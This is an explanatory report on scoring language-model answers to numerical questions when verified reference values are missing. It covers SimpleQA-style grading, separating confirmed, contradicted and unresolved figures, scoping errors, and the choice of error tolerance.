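# Scoring Language-Model Answers to Numerical Questions Without Verified Ground Truth

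## How numerical answers are graded, and what changes without a reference

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compose text from statistical patterns in their training material. Many people ask them factual questions, including ones whose answer is a number, such as a country's fertility rate, the boiling point of a chemical, or a castle's yearly visitors. Factuality evaluation measures how often such answers are true. An evaluator normally compares each answer with a reference value, also called "ground truth", which is the figure or range of figures the evaluator accepts as the standard for grading. For many questions the evaluator has no reference value, because no reliable source exists, the sources conflict, or a search fails to find one. The evaluator still needs to sort these answers, but the usual grades don't fit them because those grades depend on a reference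 value.

### An ordinary factual test

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024, made a three-way grading scheme common. About 15% of its questions ask for a number. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the answer key. An annotator wrote a question with a single answer and linked a web page that supported it. The question had to specify the scope of the answer ("which city" rather than "where", for example), and the answer had to stay the same over time. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

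In the test itself the model receives the question and replies in free text. The reply goes to a judge model, a language model that grades the answers of another model, together with the question and the reference answer. The judge model picks one of three grades:

- Correct: the reply contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it does so in cautious wording.
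- Not attempted: the reply does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is graded incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds, while admitting doubt, that van Dijk also scored. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted.

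The judge model compares two pieces of text, so it needs no knowledge of football. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with its grade on only two.

The third grade keeps silence apart from error. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, answered 5.1% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 8.6%. On that measure alone the two look much alike. But Claude 3 Haiku left three quarters of the questions unattempted and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o mini attempted nearly everything and got 90.5% wrong. (How heavily a wrong answer should count against a model is a matter for the scoring rule.)

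Answer keys also have faults. OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and the answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. After checking the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty because they were ambiguous, had more than one right answer, or had reputable sources that disagreed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions, in part by removing numerical questions whose sources differed from the reference value by more than 5%.

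Both teams discarded questions whose answers were missing or disputed. A test designer can do that, but someone who needs to know whether a model's figure for a particular district and year is right can't discard the question.

### Memory and search

A model can answer from memory, using only what its parameters retain from training, or it can first query a search engine and read the results. OpenAI ran its SimpleQA tests without browsing. Haas and colleagues also withheld all tools, and the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% of the questions right. They found that performance on the same questions was nearly perfect with tools switched on.

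*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate question sets for memory and search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the memory set and 73.2% on the search set, while GPT-4.1 scored 51.5% and 64.6%. Because the questions differ, the gap between a model's two scores does not measure how much search adds. But the two models rank in opposite order on the two sets, so a factuality score means little unless the reader knows which condition produced it.

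The condition also affects what an evaluator can check, since a model that searched may leave a record of the pages it used, while a model that answered from memory leaves none. A figure found by searching may be wrong because the page was wrong or because the model misread it. The near-perfect score with tools is weak evidence about obscure figures, because two annotators had already found the answers to those questions on the web. When the evaluator's own search finds nothing, the model's search may well find nothing either.

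### Why figures are a special case

Models do much worse on statistics than on other facts about the same places. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked the best of the models they had tested about all 54 African countries. It got 98% right on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. They also tested eight models on 100 demographic and health questions about Nigeria, such as its total fertility rate in a given year, and no model got above 31%. The three strongest scored 66–79% on matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the gap to how little of the Nigerian statistical record appears in training text. Grading may also explain part of it, because their judge model marked refusals as incorrect. We therefore can't tell from the 26% score how often the model gave a wrong figure and how often it gave none.

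A wrong figure is also hard to spot. A search can show that an invented person or book doesn't exist, but fertility rates of 4.6 and 5.2 look equally plausible, and readers would not question either one in a report.

Numerical answers can be nearly right, which is seldom a problem with names, so the evaluator has to set a tolerance, the distance from the reference value within which an answer still counts as correct. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, gives the example of a model that puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. The answer is correct to the nearest whole number but not to one decimal place. Judge models have trouble with such answers even when they are given the reference value. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge model grade each reply ten times and looked at the replies on which its grades disagreed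 most. Approximately correct numbers were one recurring type. For example, one question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model had answered three a minute, which is 180 an hour.

A number also needs context before it makes a claim. In Solatorio's scheme, each reference value carries an indicator, an entity, a time and a unit, and changing any of them can make a true figure false. Some of the faulty SimpleQA questions asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Official statistics can be ambiguous in a less obvious way. Afolabi and colleagues found that the official surveys behind their African figures "genuinely disagree", so they tied each indicator to a single source. This gives every question one answer, but a model that repeats a figure from another official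 survey can be marked wrong.

### What the missing reference takes away

Two of the three grades in the SimpleQA procedure depend on a reference answer. A reply is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and "incorrect" if it contradicts it. Without a reference answer, a grader cannot apply either definition.

A judge model will return a verdict even without a reference answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested how reliable such verdicts are. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers they could compute exactly from a database of 45,441 device records, and had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 model answers. In one condition it was given the computed answer and the tolerance, and in another only the question and the reply. They scored its verdicts with Cohen's kappa, a measure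 of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.982 with the reference value and 0.557 without it. Without the reference, the judge rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. The loss might be smaller for familiar facts, since many of these questions ask for medians or counts over large numbers of published devices, which nobody could be expected to remember. However, evaluators tend to lack references for the unfamiliar facts.

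The "not attempted" grade is easier to assign without a reference, because a reader can see whether a reply declines to give a figure. But SimpleQA's version of the grade partly depends on the answer key. In its instructions to the judge model, one example question has a reference value of 120k, and the reply "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts that value. Without a key, a grader can't apply that rule and can observe only whether the reply gives a figure.

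*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a first attempt at automatic grading that searched for matching text and typical refusal phrases. It graded 68.8% of answers correctly. It failed to recognise negations and missed invented answers that were hedged but were not refusals.

How often a model refuses to answer depends heavily on its instructions. The research organisation Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified on new models, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a prompt change made in August 2026. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI then added a few lines telling the model that this was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Across the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Evaluators who report a refusal rate should therefore also report the prompt.

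### Two questions to keep apart

The SimpleQA grades combine what the model did with what the evaluator found out about its answer. This isn't a problem with a good answer key, because the evaluator can mark every figure the model offers as right or wrong. Without one, the evaluator has to record the two separately.

| What the model did | What the evaluator could establish about the figure |
|---|---|
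| Put forward a committed figure: a number or range offered as its answer, with or without cautious wording | Confirmed: it matches an adequate reference value<br>Contradicted: an adequate reference value shows it to be wrong<br>Unresolved: the evaluator could do neither |
| Gave a non-committal answer: discussed the question or listed candidates, but settled on no figure | No committed figure to check |
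| Refused: declined to give any figure, for lack of knowledge or on policy grounds | No committed figure to check |

Hedged answers have no separate row. "Probably about 4,000" contains a committed figure, so it belongs in the top row. A reply that names three possible values without choosing one belongs in the middle row.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, piloted on 30 test cases. Mohammadi gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question, and he graded each part by whether the material covered it and how the model handled it. Under his rules, a hedged claim still counts as a claim. He counts refusals on safety or policy grounds separately, because otherwise a model that refused more would look more careful than it was. However, his material was both the model's source and the grader's standard, and an evaluator has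 no such shared text when a model answers from memory.

The right-hand column uses "confirmed" and "contradicted" instead of "correct" and "incorrect" because its entries depend on the evidence the evaluator found. Whether a figure is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone can check it, so a correct figure can still be unresolved.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) provide a large-scale example in *LLMPEDIA*. They had models write encyclopedia articles from memory, split a sample of the articles into single claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample from GPT-5 mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims and refuted 1.2%. It was insufficient for the other 30.5%, which they stress does not mean those claims are false. Most of the claims are not figures, but the same distinction applies to numerical answers. The verdict can also depend on which sources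 are checked. One article, on the annual meeting of a computational linguistics society, yielded ten claims, of which Wikipedia supported four and could not settle six. When Saeed and Razniewski added the other websites, they found support for five of those six.

Graders can easily mistake an unresolved answer for a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues told the annotators vetting proposed answers for their memory test to label an answer inaccurate if sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it online, or if the matter was in dispute. This is sensible for building a test, since the team could correct or drop the question. But applying the same rule to a model's figures would count every failed search as an error by the model. Calling a figure fabricated would be even less justified, because that is a claim about where the figure came from and needs separate evidence.

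Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 numerical questions and records one answer to each. The model refuses 40 times and gives a non-committal answer 20 times, which leaves 140 answers that commit to a figure. The evaluator then looks for reference values.

| Invented example: 200 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Refusals | 40 |
| Non-committal answers | 20 |
| Committed figures, confirmed | 42 |
| Committed figures, contradicted | 28 |
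| Committed figures, unresolved | 70 |

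## What makes a figure checkable

At the end of the invented example, the evaluator could neither confirm nor contradict 70 committed figures. A better search might settle some of them within an hour, others would need a record that nobody kept, and a few may be worded too loosely for any record to settle.

A figure is verifiable, relative to a given set of records and amount of effort, if a person with those records could confirm or contradict it by spending that effort. An archivist may therefore be able to verify a figure that someone with a search engine and ten minutes cannot.

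Suppose a model states that a small castle admitted 41,200 people in 1987. Someone might call this claim "checkable" in any of three senses:

- Checkable in principle: an observation could have settled it. A person at the gate in 1987 could have counted, whether or not anyone did.
- Checkable from existing records: a surviving record would settle it, such as a box of ticket books in the castle's office.
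- Checked by this evaluator: the evaluator found such a record and compared the figures.

A figure may be checkable in principle even if no record of it survives or the evaluator never finds the record. The grade "unresolved" means only that this evaluator did not complete the check.

Coverage, the share of committed figures for which the evaluator found an adequate reference value, therefore depends partly on the evaluator. In the invented example, it is 70 out of 140, or 50%. If the evaluator searched for another day and found adequate reference values for 14 more figures, coverage would rise to 60% even though the model's answers were the same. Anyone who reports coverage should also report which sources they searched and for how long.

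### What a claim has to fix

A numerical claim can be checked only if it determines what to look for. To do that, it has to specify seven things, and the question "How many visitors does the castle get?" specifies almost none of them.

| Element | What the question leaves open | One possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A yearly total, a daily average or a peak | Yearly total |
| Population | Paying adults only, or also children and school parties | Everyone admitted |
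| Place | The keep alone, or the grounds and café too | The keep |
| Date | A calendar year, a summer season or a financial year | Calendar year 2019 |
| Unit | Single persons or thousands | Single persons |
| Definition | Whether someone who comes twice counts once or twice | Each day's admission counts separately |
| Source | Ticket sales, a gate counter or a tourist board's survey | The operator's ticket records |

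With these choices, the question becomes "According to the operator's ticket records, how many daily admissions to the castle keep, by visitors of any age, took place in calendar year 2019?" The wording is clumsy, but two people checking it separately would look for the same number. The list is longer than the one in Solatorio's scheme, described earlier, because two statistics with the same name can still differ in population, definition or source.

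An evaluator need not settle every detail. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, offer a usable rule: an open detail is "material" if changing it moves the answer by more than the tolerance. They applied it to Indian mutual funds and compiled fourteen kinds of detail that a financial question can leave open. Asked for "the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund", a model could correctly give any of these figures:

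- 13.97% a year over three years, for the plan that investors buy through a distributor
- 14.72% a year over the same period, for the cheaper plan that they buy directly
- 15.12% a year, for an investor in the distributor plan who took regular payouts
- 13.66% a year over five years, for someone who invested a fixed sum each month in the direct plan
- 15.67% a year over five years, for someone who invested a single lump sum in that plan

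The evaluator has to choose an interpretation of the question before seeing the answer, because choosing afterward would let them mark any of the five figures as correct. If the question omits a detail that affects the answer and the model doesn't state which interpretation it used, the evaluator can confirm the figure under one interpretation but can't establish that it answers the question.

### True numbers attached to the wrong thing

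A model can also get one of the seven elements wrong when both the question and the source specify it. Smink (2026) studied such scoping errors, in which a model attaches a number to the wrong year, unit, population, condition or source, in a TU Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*. In one case, a table gave a company's balance as $1,701 million at the end of 2013 and $1,171 million at the end of 2014, and the model reported $1,701 million for 2014. In another, the model was checking a claim about how many people US police shot dead between April 2020 and April 2021. It added a count for all of 2020 to its own estimate for all of 2021 and got 2,189, more than twice the figure in the claim.

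Smink read 79 reasoning traces from a small model with 7 billion parameters. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. In 38 of the traces the model checked numerical claims against retrieved evidence, and in the other 41 it answered questions about company reports. Scoping errors appeared in 17 of the fact-checking traces (44.7%) and 11 of the question-answering traces (26.8%). Smink judged that these errors contributed to a wrong final answer in 6 of those 17 traces and 9 of those 11.

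In fact-checking, scoping errors were almost as common in traces with correct verdicts (8 of 19) as in traces with incorrect ones (9 of 19). The model had only three verdicts to choose from, so it could misread a number and still pick the right verdict. In question answering, where the answer was usually a number, scoping errors appeared in 10 of the 15 incorrect traces and only 1 of the 26 correct ones.

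These percentages are rough. One person did most of the labelling. A second annotator labelled about half of the traces, and the two agreed only weakly (kappa = 0.312) before they resolved their differences. Smink also ran an automatic pipeline on the full test sets, which flagged 34.6% of 2,495 fact-checking traces and 29.2% of 1,147 question-answering traces, but its labels matched the human ones only moderately. The thesis gives good evidence that scoping errors are a common kind of mistake in a small model, but much less evidence of how often current large models make them.

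Yadav and colleagues tested larger models for a related failure they call "frame collapse", where a model settles on one reading of a question with several possible readings, without establishing that reading or stating it. In their first study, a lookup tool returned either every candidate record, clearly labelled, or a single record with an ambiguous field name and a figure the user hadn't asked for. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B answered the same 14 questions in three wordings. Together they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 with the labelled records and 96 out of 126 with the ambiguous one. For example, when asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, GPT-4.1 received a figure named "growth" and reported it as the inflow, but the figure was the month's change in assets, 2.9 times the true inflow. Of five further models, four gave between 99 and 113 wrong answers out of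 126. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38, and mostly pointed out the gap or asked the user what they meant.

That condition was designed to induce errors, so 96 out of 126 is not an error rate for ordinary use. Yadav and colleagues present the study as evidence of how such answers arise, not how often. Another limitation is that an AI model coded the answers, although a finance-trained colleague who recoded 50 of them agreed closely with it on which were wrong.

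The second study was closer to normal conditions. Eleven current models received real price records with both plans labelled, and most set out both. Of the 713 answers to open questions that stated a figure, 149 chose one reading without saying so, and five models produced 140 of those. Where an answer had to assume how the investor had put money in, all 81 answers that didn't state their assumption assumed a lump sum, although the investor had written "I have been investing... since 2021". A third study gave models access to an investor's profile and asked what a sale would pay out. When Yadav and colleagues removed the investor's country of residence from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for an Indian resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the country was missing. They had picked that model because it had failed in trial runs. Two newer models looked up the facts they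 needed and answered correctly every time.

Searching the source for the number will not catch these answers, because the number is there. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the answers from the ambiguous-record condition, 44 of which put the user's label on a figure that measured something else. Given the data and the intended reading, the judge identified 17 of the 44. It identified 40 when it was also given a description of what each data field measured. Similarly, an evaluator working by hand who finds "41,200" on a page about the castle still has to check that the population, the year and the rest of the list match.

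### Figures that hold only for a time

Dates cause particular trouble because a figure can be correct one day and wrong the next. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, built a benchmark of 916 questions from Norwegian law to study this. Each question asks what amount in kroner, percentage, age limit or multiple of Norway's National Insurance basic amount was in force on a stated date. A program extracted the values and each provision's dated history from Lovdata, a database of Norwegian legal texts. The main analysis used the 880 questions that remained after exclusions for wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and similar faults.

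The history allows the scorer to separate two kinds of error that an ordinary answer key would merge:

- Correct: the answer equals the value in force on the date in the question.
- Outdated: it equals a value from an earlier version of the same provision.
- Wrong: the scorer could read a number, but it is neither of these.
- Uninterpretable: the scorer found no answer line, no number or more than one number. Refusals go here too.

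In this report's terms, "correct" answers are confirmed, and "outdated" and "wrong" answers are contradicted. The "uninterpretable" class covers refusals, non-committal answers and answers in the wrong format. Every question has an answer key, so no readable answer is left unresolved.

Nicolaysen ran the benchmark twice and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before each run. The table gives the share of all 880 answers that fell into each class. For models in both runs, the figures come from the first run, and those from the second were nearly the same.

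| Model | Run | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | First | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Second | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | Second | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | First | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Second | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |
| NB-Llama 8B | First | 8.5% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
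| Gemma 4 26B | Second | 7.6% | 4.0% | 50.0% | 38.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | First | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| NorMistral 7B | First | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Out-of-date knowledge seems to explain only a small part of models' errors on figures that change. Opus 5.5 gave 57 outdated answers and 408 wrong ones, and 359 of the wrong ones matched no value in the provision's recorded history. Some of these may be genuine values from before that history begins, so at most 359 were values that never applied.

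Nicolaysen's main hypothesis was that models give outdated answers more often for values that took effect after their training data ends. He could not test this properly in the first run because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had only 9 and 1 questions about such recent values, and Haiku 4.5, which had 56, gave no readable answer to any of them. In the second run, which pooled five models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for values after the cutoff than for those before it (95% interval 7.7 to 28.9). But recent values have more predecessors, on average roughly eight to ten compared with about six, so a model that guesses is more likely to match one by chance. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent differing value as outdated, so that each question had only one such value to match, the difference fell to 3.9 points (interval −3.6 to 12.7). He therefore does not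 consider the support for the hypothesis robust, although it held in all the other planned variants of the analysis.

A class label also doesn't show why a model gave a number. An "outdated" answer may come from a model that knows only the old value, or from one that knows the whole series and picked the wrong year. In 219 of the 880 questions, the preceding value equals the current one, so a model that knows only the old value scores as correct. The people who build the key also find it hard to assign dates. In the final check of 40 questions, a second extraction by a language model agreed with the benchmark on all 40 values and 38 of their start dates, but on only 31 of their end dates. Nicolaysen keeps the questions private so that they don't leak into training data, so outsiders can't check the keys.

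### Four kinds of missing reference

Norwegian law is an easy case because one official text sets every value and its dates. Elsewhere, a reference value can be missing in four ways, each requiring a different response.

A figure the evaluator did not find may still exist in, for example, a printed yearbook, a table inside a scanned document or a page in another language. Further searching helps, as it did when Saeed and Razniewski looked beyond Wikipedia.

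A figure may also be revised. Unlike a change in the law, which sets a new value for a new period, a revision changes the value for the same period. For example, a statistical office may publish one estimate of a country's 2024 economic growth in early 2025 and a different one a year later. If a model learned the early figure and the evaluator consults the later one, their answers will differ even though both match what the office published. The evaluator therefore has to specify both the period the figure refers to and the date it was published.

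Sources can give different figures for the same quantity on the same date. The official surveys behind Afolabi and colleagues' African health figures disagree in this way, and so do many counts of deaths in conflicts. More searching tends to turn up more figures, so the evaluator needs to set a rule in advance for picking one source or accepting a range.

A quantity may never have been measured. A search for it may then find nothing, which looks the same as failing to find an existing record. To help tell these apart, the evaluator can ask who would have had a reason to count and whether they publish their counts. The search may instead find a figure that people have published and repeated even though no one measured the quantity, and an evaluator can easily mistake it for an adequate reference value.

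### A published figure that could not be true

Max Singer described a case of this kind in "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers", a 1971 essay reprinted in The Arizona Skeptic (1992). People generally assumed at the time that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion worth of property a year. The research organisation RAND and the US Attorney General both used such estimates.

The usual estimate of how much heroin addicts stole came from multiplying a few round numbers. If 100,000 addicts each spent $30 a day on heroin, they needed about $1.1 billion a year. Dealers in stolen goods paid them perhaps a quarter of what the goods were worth, so they had to steal $4 billion to $5 billion in goods. More careful estimates allowed for time in prison, stolen cash, drug dealing and prostitution, and still came to about $1 billion.

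Singer instead estimated the total stolen in the main kinds of theft and attributed all of it to addicts, since addicts cannot steal more than all thieves together.

| Kind of theft | Singer's assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1% of $15 billion in retail sales | $150 million |
| Burglary | 500,000 burglaries at $200 each | $100 million |
| Robbery | 800,000 robberies at $100 each | $80 million |

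The sum is $330 million, which Singer rounded to "some $300 million". Most of the assumptions were generous. The burglary figure has one household in five suffering a break-in every year, and the robbery figure has one person in ten losing property to a mugger. He thought a quarter of a billion dollars the better estimate, since some thieves are not addicts. (The text in The Arizona Skeptic gives the robbery total as $8 million. Redoing the multiplication shows that a zero is missing, and an evaluator who copied the printed figure would have taken over the mistake.)

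None of Singer's inputs was a measurement either, and he wrote that readers could substitute their own. His argument works because it leaves so much room for error. If the true total were twice his sum, it would be $660 million, still only a third of the lowest figure in circulation. An evaluator can therefore sometimes contradict a figure without confirming another. An upper limit is an adequate reference value for that purpose if the evaluator can defend each step in deriving it.

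Singer used the same method to check the number of addicts. If theft paid for most of the heroin sold on the street, a lower estimate of theft implied fewer addicts, and he thought 70,000 more likely than 100,000. He also tested an estimate of 200,000 against the city's population. About a fifth of street addicts were black men aged 16 to 25, so the estimate implied 40,000 addicts in a group he put at 140,000, or nearly one in three. Singer found that implausible. His comparison contains an inconsistency of the kind Smink looked for, because he introduces the 140,000 as all black residents of that age and then treats them all as men. If the figure did include women, the implied share of men who were addicts would be about twice as high, and 200,000 would be even less believable.

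Such figures can be based on very little evidence. Singer recounts in a footnote that a US Senate committee on organised crime published an estimate in the early 1950s that illegal gambling took in $20 billion a year. A staff member later explained that one source had said $12 billion and another $30 billion, so the committee picked $20 billion as the balance between them. An evaluator who found all three figures might have concluded that the sources disputed the amount, when nobody had measured it. Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, again questioned the estimates of heroin addiction and asked why such statistics arise and what part they play in policy.

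### Knowing the fact or knowing the literature

A model trained on the newspapers and reports of 1970 would probably have answered that addicts stole $2 billion to $5 billion a year. An evaluator who used RAND's figure as the reference value would have marked that answer as confirmed, and another model's reasoned estimate of $250 million as contradicted. The match would have shown that the first model could reproduce what people had published about addict theft, not that it could estimate how much addicts stole.

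A match with a published figure shows more or less about a model's accuracy depending on how the figure relates to the fact. A Norwegian statutory amount is the fact itself, because the regulation sets it. A fertility rate from a survey is an estimate, so a model that reproduces it has the true rate right only to within the survey's error. The figure for addict theft came from multiplying guesses together, so reproducing it shows only that the model has learned what the literature reports. A match may also be luck, even when the published figure is the fact itself. Opus 5.5 answered 70.8% of Nicolaysen's percentage questions correctly and 32.9% of the questions about amounts in kroner. Part of that gap could come from guessing, since Nicolaysen notes that chance matches with earlier values are a particular problem for percentages.

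Before accepting a published figure as a reference value for a claim about the world, an evaluator should trace it to a count, a measurement or a rule that sets it. If the evaluator finds only documents that repeat the number, the answer stays unresolved, however many of them agree with it. The evaluator can still record that the answer matches the figure in a named source, which anyone can check.

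The wording of an answer also affects whether the evidence supports it. If a model writes "addicts steal $2 billion to $5 billion a year", Singer's limit contradicts the answer, because it is a claim about theft. The same evidence confirms the answer if the model writes that people commonly assumed this in 1970, since that is a claim about the literature.

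## How close a figure must be to count as correct

An evaluator who has found an adequate reference value still has to set a tolerance. Suppose the castle's ticket books turn up and show 40,000 admissions in 1987, where the model had said 41,200. If x is the model's figure and r the reference value, the evaluator can measure the gap in three ways:

- Absolute error is |x − r|, in the unit of the question. Here it is 1,200 admissions, so the answer fails a tolerance of 1,000.
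- Relative error is |x − r| ÷ |r|, the gap as a share of the reference value. Here it is 3%, so the answer passes a tolerance of 5%.
- Logarithmic error is |log₁₀(x ÷ r)|, which counts powers of ten. Here it is 0.013, so the answer passes a tolerance of 0.1, which accepts anything from about 31,800 to 50,400.

The three measures can rank bad answers differently:

| Answer (reference value 40,000) | Absolute error | Relative error | Logarithmic error |
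|---|---|---|---|
| 41,200 | 1,200 | 3% | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 0.301 |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 100% | 0.301 |
| 400 | 39,600 | 99% | 2 |

If the true value is 40,000, relative error scores an answer of 400 about the same as one of 80,000, because a positive answer that is too low is always off by less than 100%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) also points out that swapping the predicted and actual values changes a percentage error. Logarithmic error treats an answer of half the true value the same as one of double, and *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) uses it for that reason in a study of how people read charts whose values span many powers of ten. The choice between relative and logarithmic error hardly matters with a tolerance of a few per cent, but it does matter when an evaluator averages errors or grades rough estimates.

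For rough estimates, an evaluator can give partial credit. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) takes its rule from school science contests and subtracts a third of a point for each power of ten between the answer and the reference value. An answer of 400,000 for the castle would score 0.67, and one off by a factor of 1,000 or more would score zero.

Relative and logarithmic error are both undefined when the reference value is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models predict how many students completed particular university programmes, and in 209 of 608 cases the true number was zero. The paper added one to both the predicted and true numbers before taking the logarithm. Relative error also makes little sense for years, coordinates or temperatures in Celsius, where zero is set by convention. For example, a tolerance of one per cent on the year 1987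 would accept answers that are almost 20 years off.

### The ranges in SimpleQA Verified

The original SimpleQA instructions required the judge model to check that a number was correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In SimpleQA Verified, published in September 2025, Haas and colleagues replaced that rule with an accepted range written into each numerical reference answer. They made this change near the end of a longer clean-up, and at each step they recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

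| Step | Questions left | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove other questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
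| Remove numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add accepted ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

To apply their 5% limit on disagreement between numerical sources, Haas and colleagues had a language model that could run code compare the reference value with the linked pages and with answers from models that could search. This step removed 44 questions. They then set a range for each remaining numerical answer, following these rules:

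| Rule | Kind of answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | 89 (44%) |
| About ±1% | Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | 84 (42%) |
| About ±5% | Large quantities, generally above 10,000 | 12 (6%) |
| Excluded | Identifiers, codes and faulty data | 16 (8%) |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference value is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, so a model's answer of 8,333, previously marked wrong, now counts as correct.

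The questions did not change when the ranges were added, so the rise from 56.5 to 58.4 probably comes from the grading alone. That is roughly 20 more correct answers, if the model attempted nearly every question, as it did on the final set. Only 96 questions received a margin of 1% or 5%, so the ranges may have changed the grade on about one in five of them.

Read strictly, the rules give a reference value of 9,900 a margin of 99 (1%) but a reference value of 10,100 a margin of 505 (5%). A question can also pass the source check when two published values differ by 3%, and an answer matching one of them can then be marked wrong under a 1% margin. Haas and colleagues set a range for each question, which may have prevented some of these problems. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738 degrees, they accept 33.7586 to 33.8022. A 1% margin would have allowed a third of a degree either way, or more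 than 30 kilometres.

### The "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle

Another question in the set asks for "the exact number of visitors who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018". The reference value is 2,111,578, and the 5% rule accepts any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model answered 2,111,532, which it called the exact number according to official figures. The old grader marked this answer wrong, and the new one marks it correct.

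The answer is only 46 visitors too low, which doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know how busy the castle was. But the question asked for the exact number, and the model claimed to give it. The reference value confirms that about 2.1 million people came, but contradicts the statement that the official count was 2,111,532. A single grade of "correct" would not record that the exact figure was wrong.

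The range also accepts much less informed answers. A model could guess 2.2 million from the castle's general popularity and pass. The figure for 2017 or 2019 would also pass, despite being a scoping error, if that year's attendance differed from the correct year's by less than 5%. But "2 million", which is correct to the nearest million, falls just below the range and fails.

### What wide and narrow tolerances reward

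A wide tolerance accepts informed estimates as correct. This suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's figures are good enough for planning, but a match then gives little evidence that the model remembers the published figure. The acceptable width depends on how much the true answers vary. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested this on calculations that hospital physicists do. It looked for the single fixed answer that would pass most often. In nearly every group of questions, that answer passed at most 8% of the time. In the hardest group of beam-calibration questions, where the tolerance was only 0.5%, it passed 29% of the time because the correct doses are so similar. An evaluator of remembered statistics can run the same check by scoring one typical value as the answer to every question of the same kind.

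A wrong method can also produce an answer within the tolerance. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes a physicist might make and computed the answers they would produce. When a mistake typically moved the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected 71–100% of the resulting answers. When it typically moved the answer by less than the tolerance, the grader rejected at most 48%. In the hardest calibration questions, the grader never rejected answers that left out either of two corrections.

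A narrow tolerance can fail answers over rounding. *VADE* (2026), which tests financial analysis under a strict standard, failed one answer for giving 86.64% where the division comes to 86.63%, and another for writing 108% instead of 108.0%. Such cases made up 2.8% of its failed answers, so they distorted the results only slightly. Rounding matters more for small numbers. For example, giving Philippine growth as 6% instead of 5.7% is a relative error of 5.3%. A narrow tolerance can also fail answers that a model learned from an earlier edition of the data.

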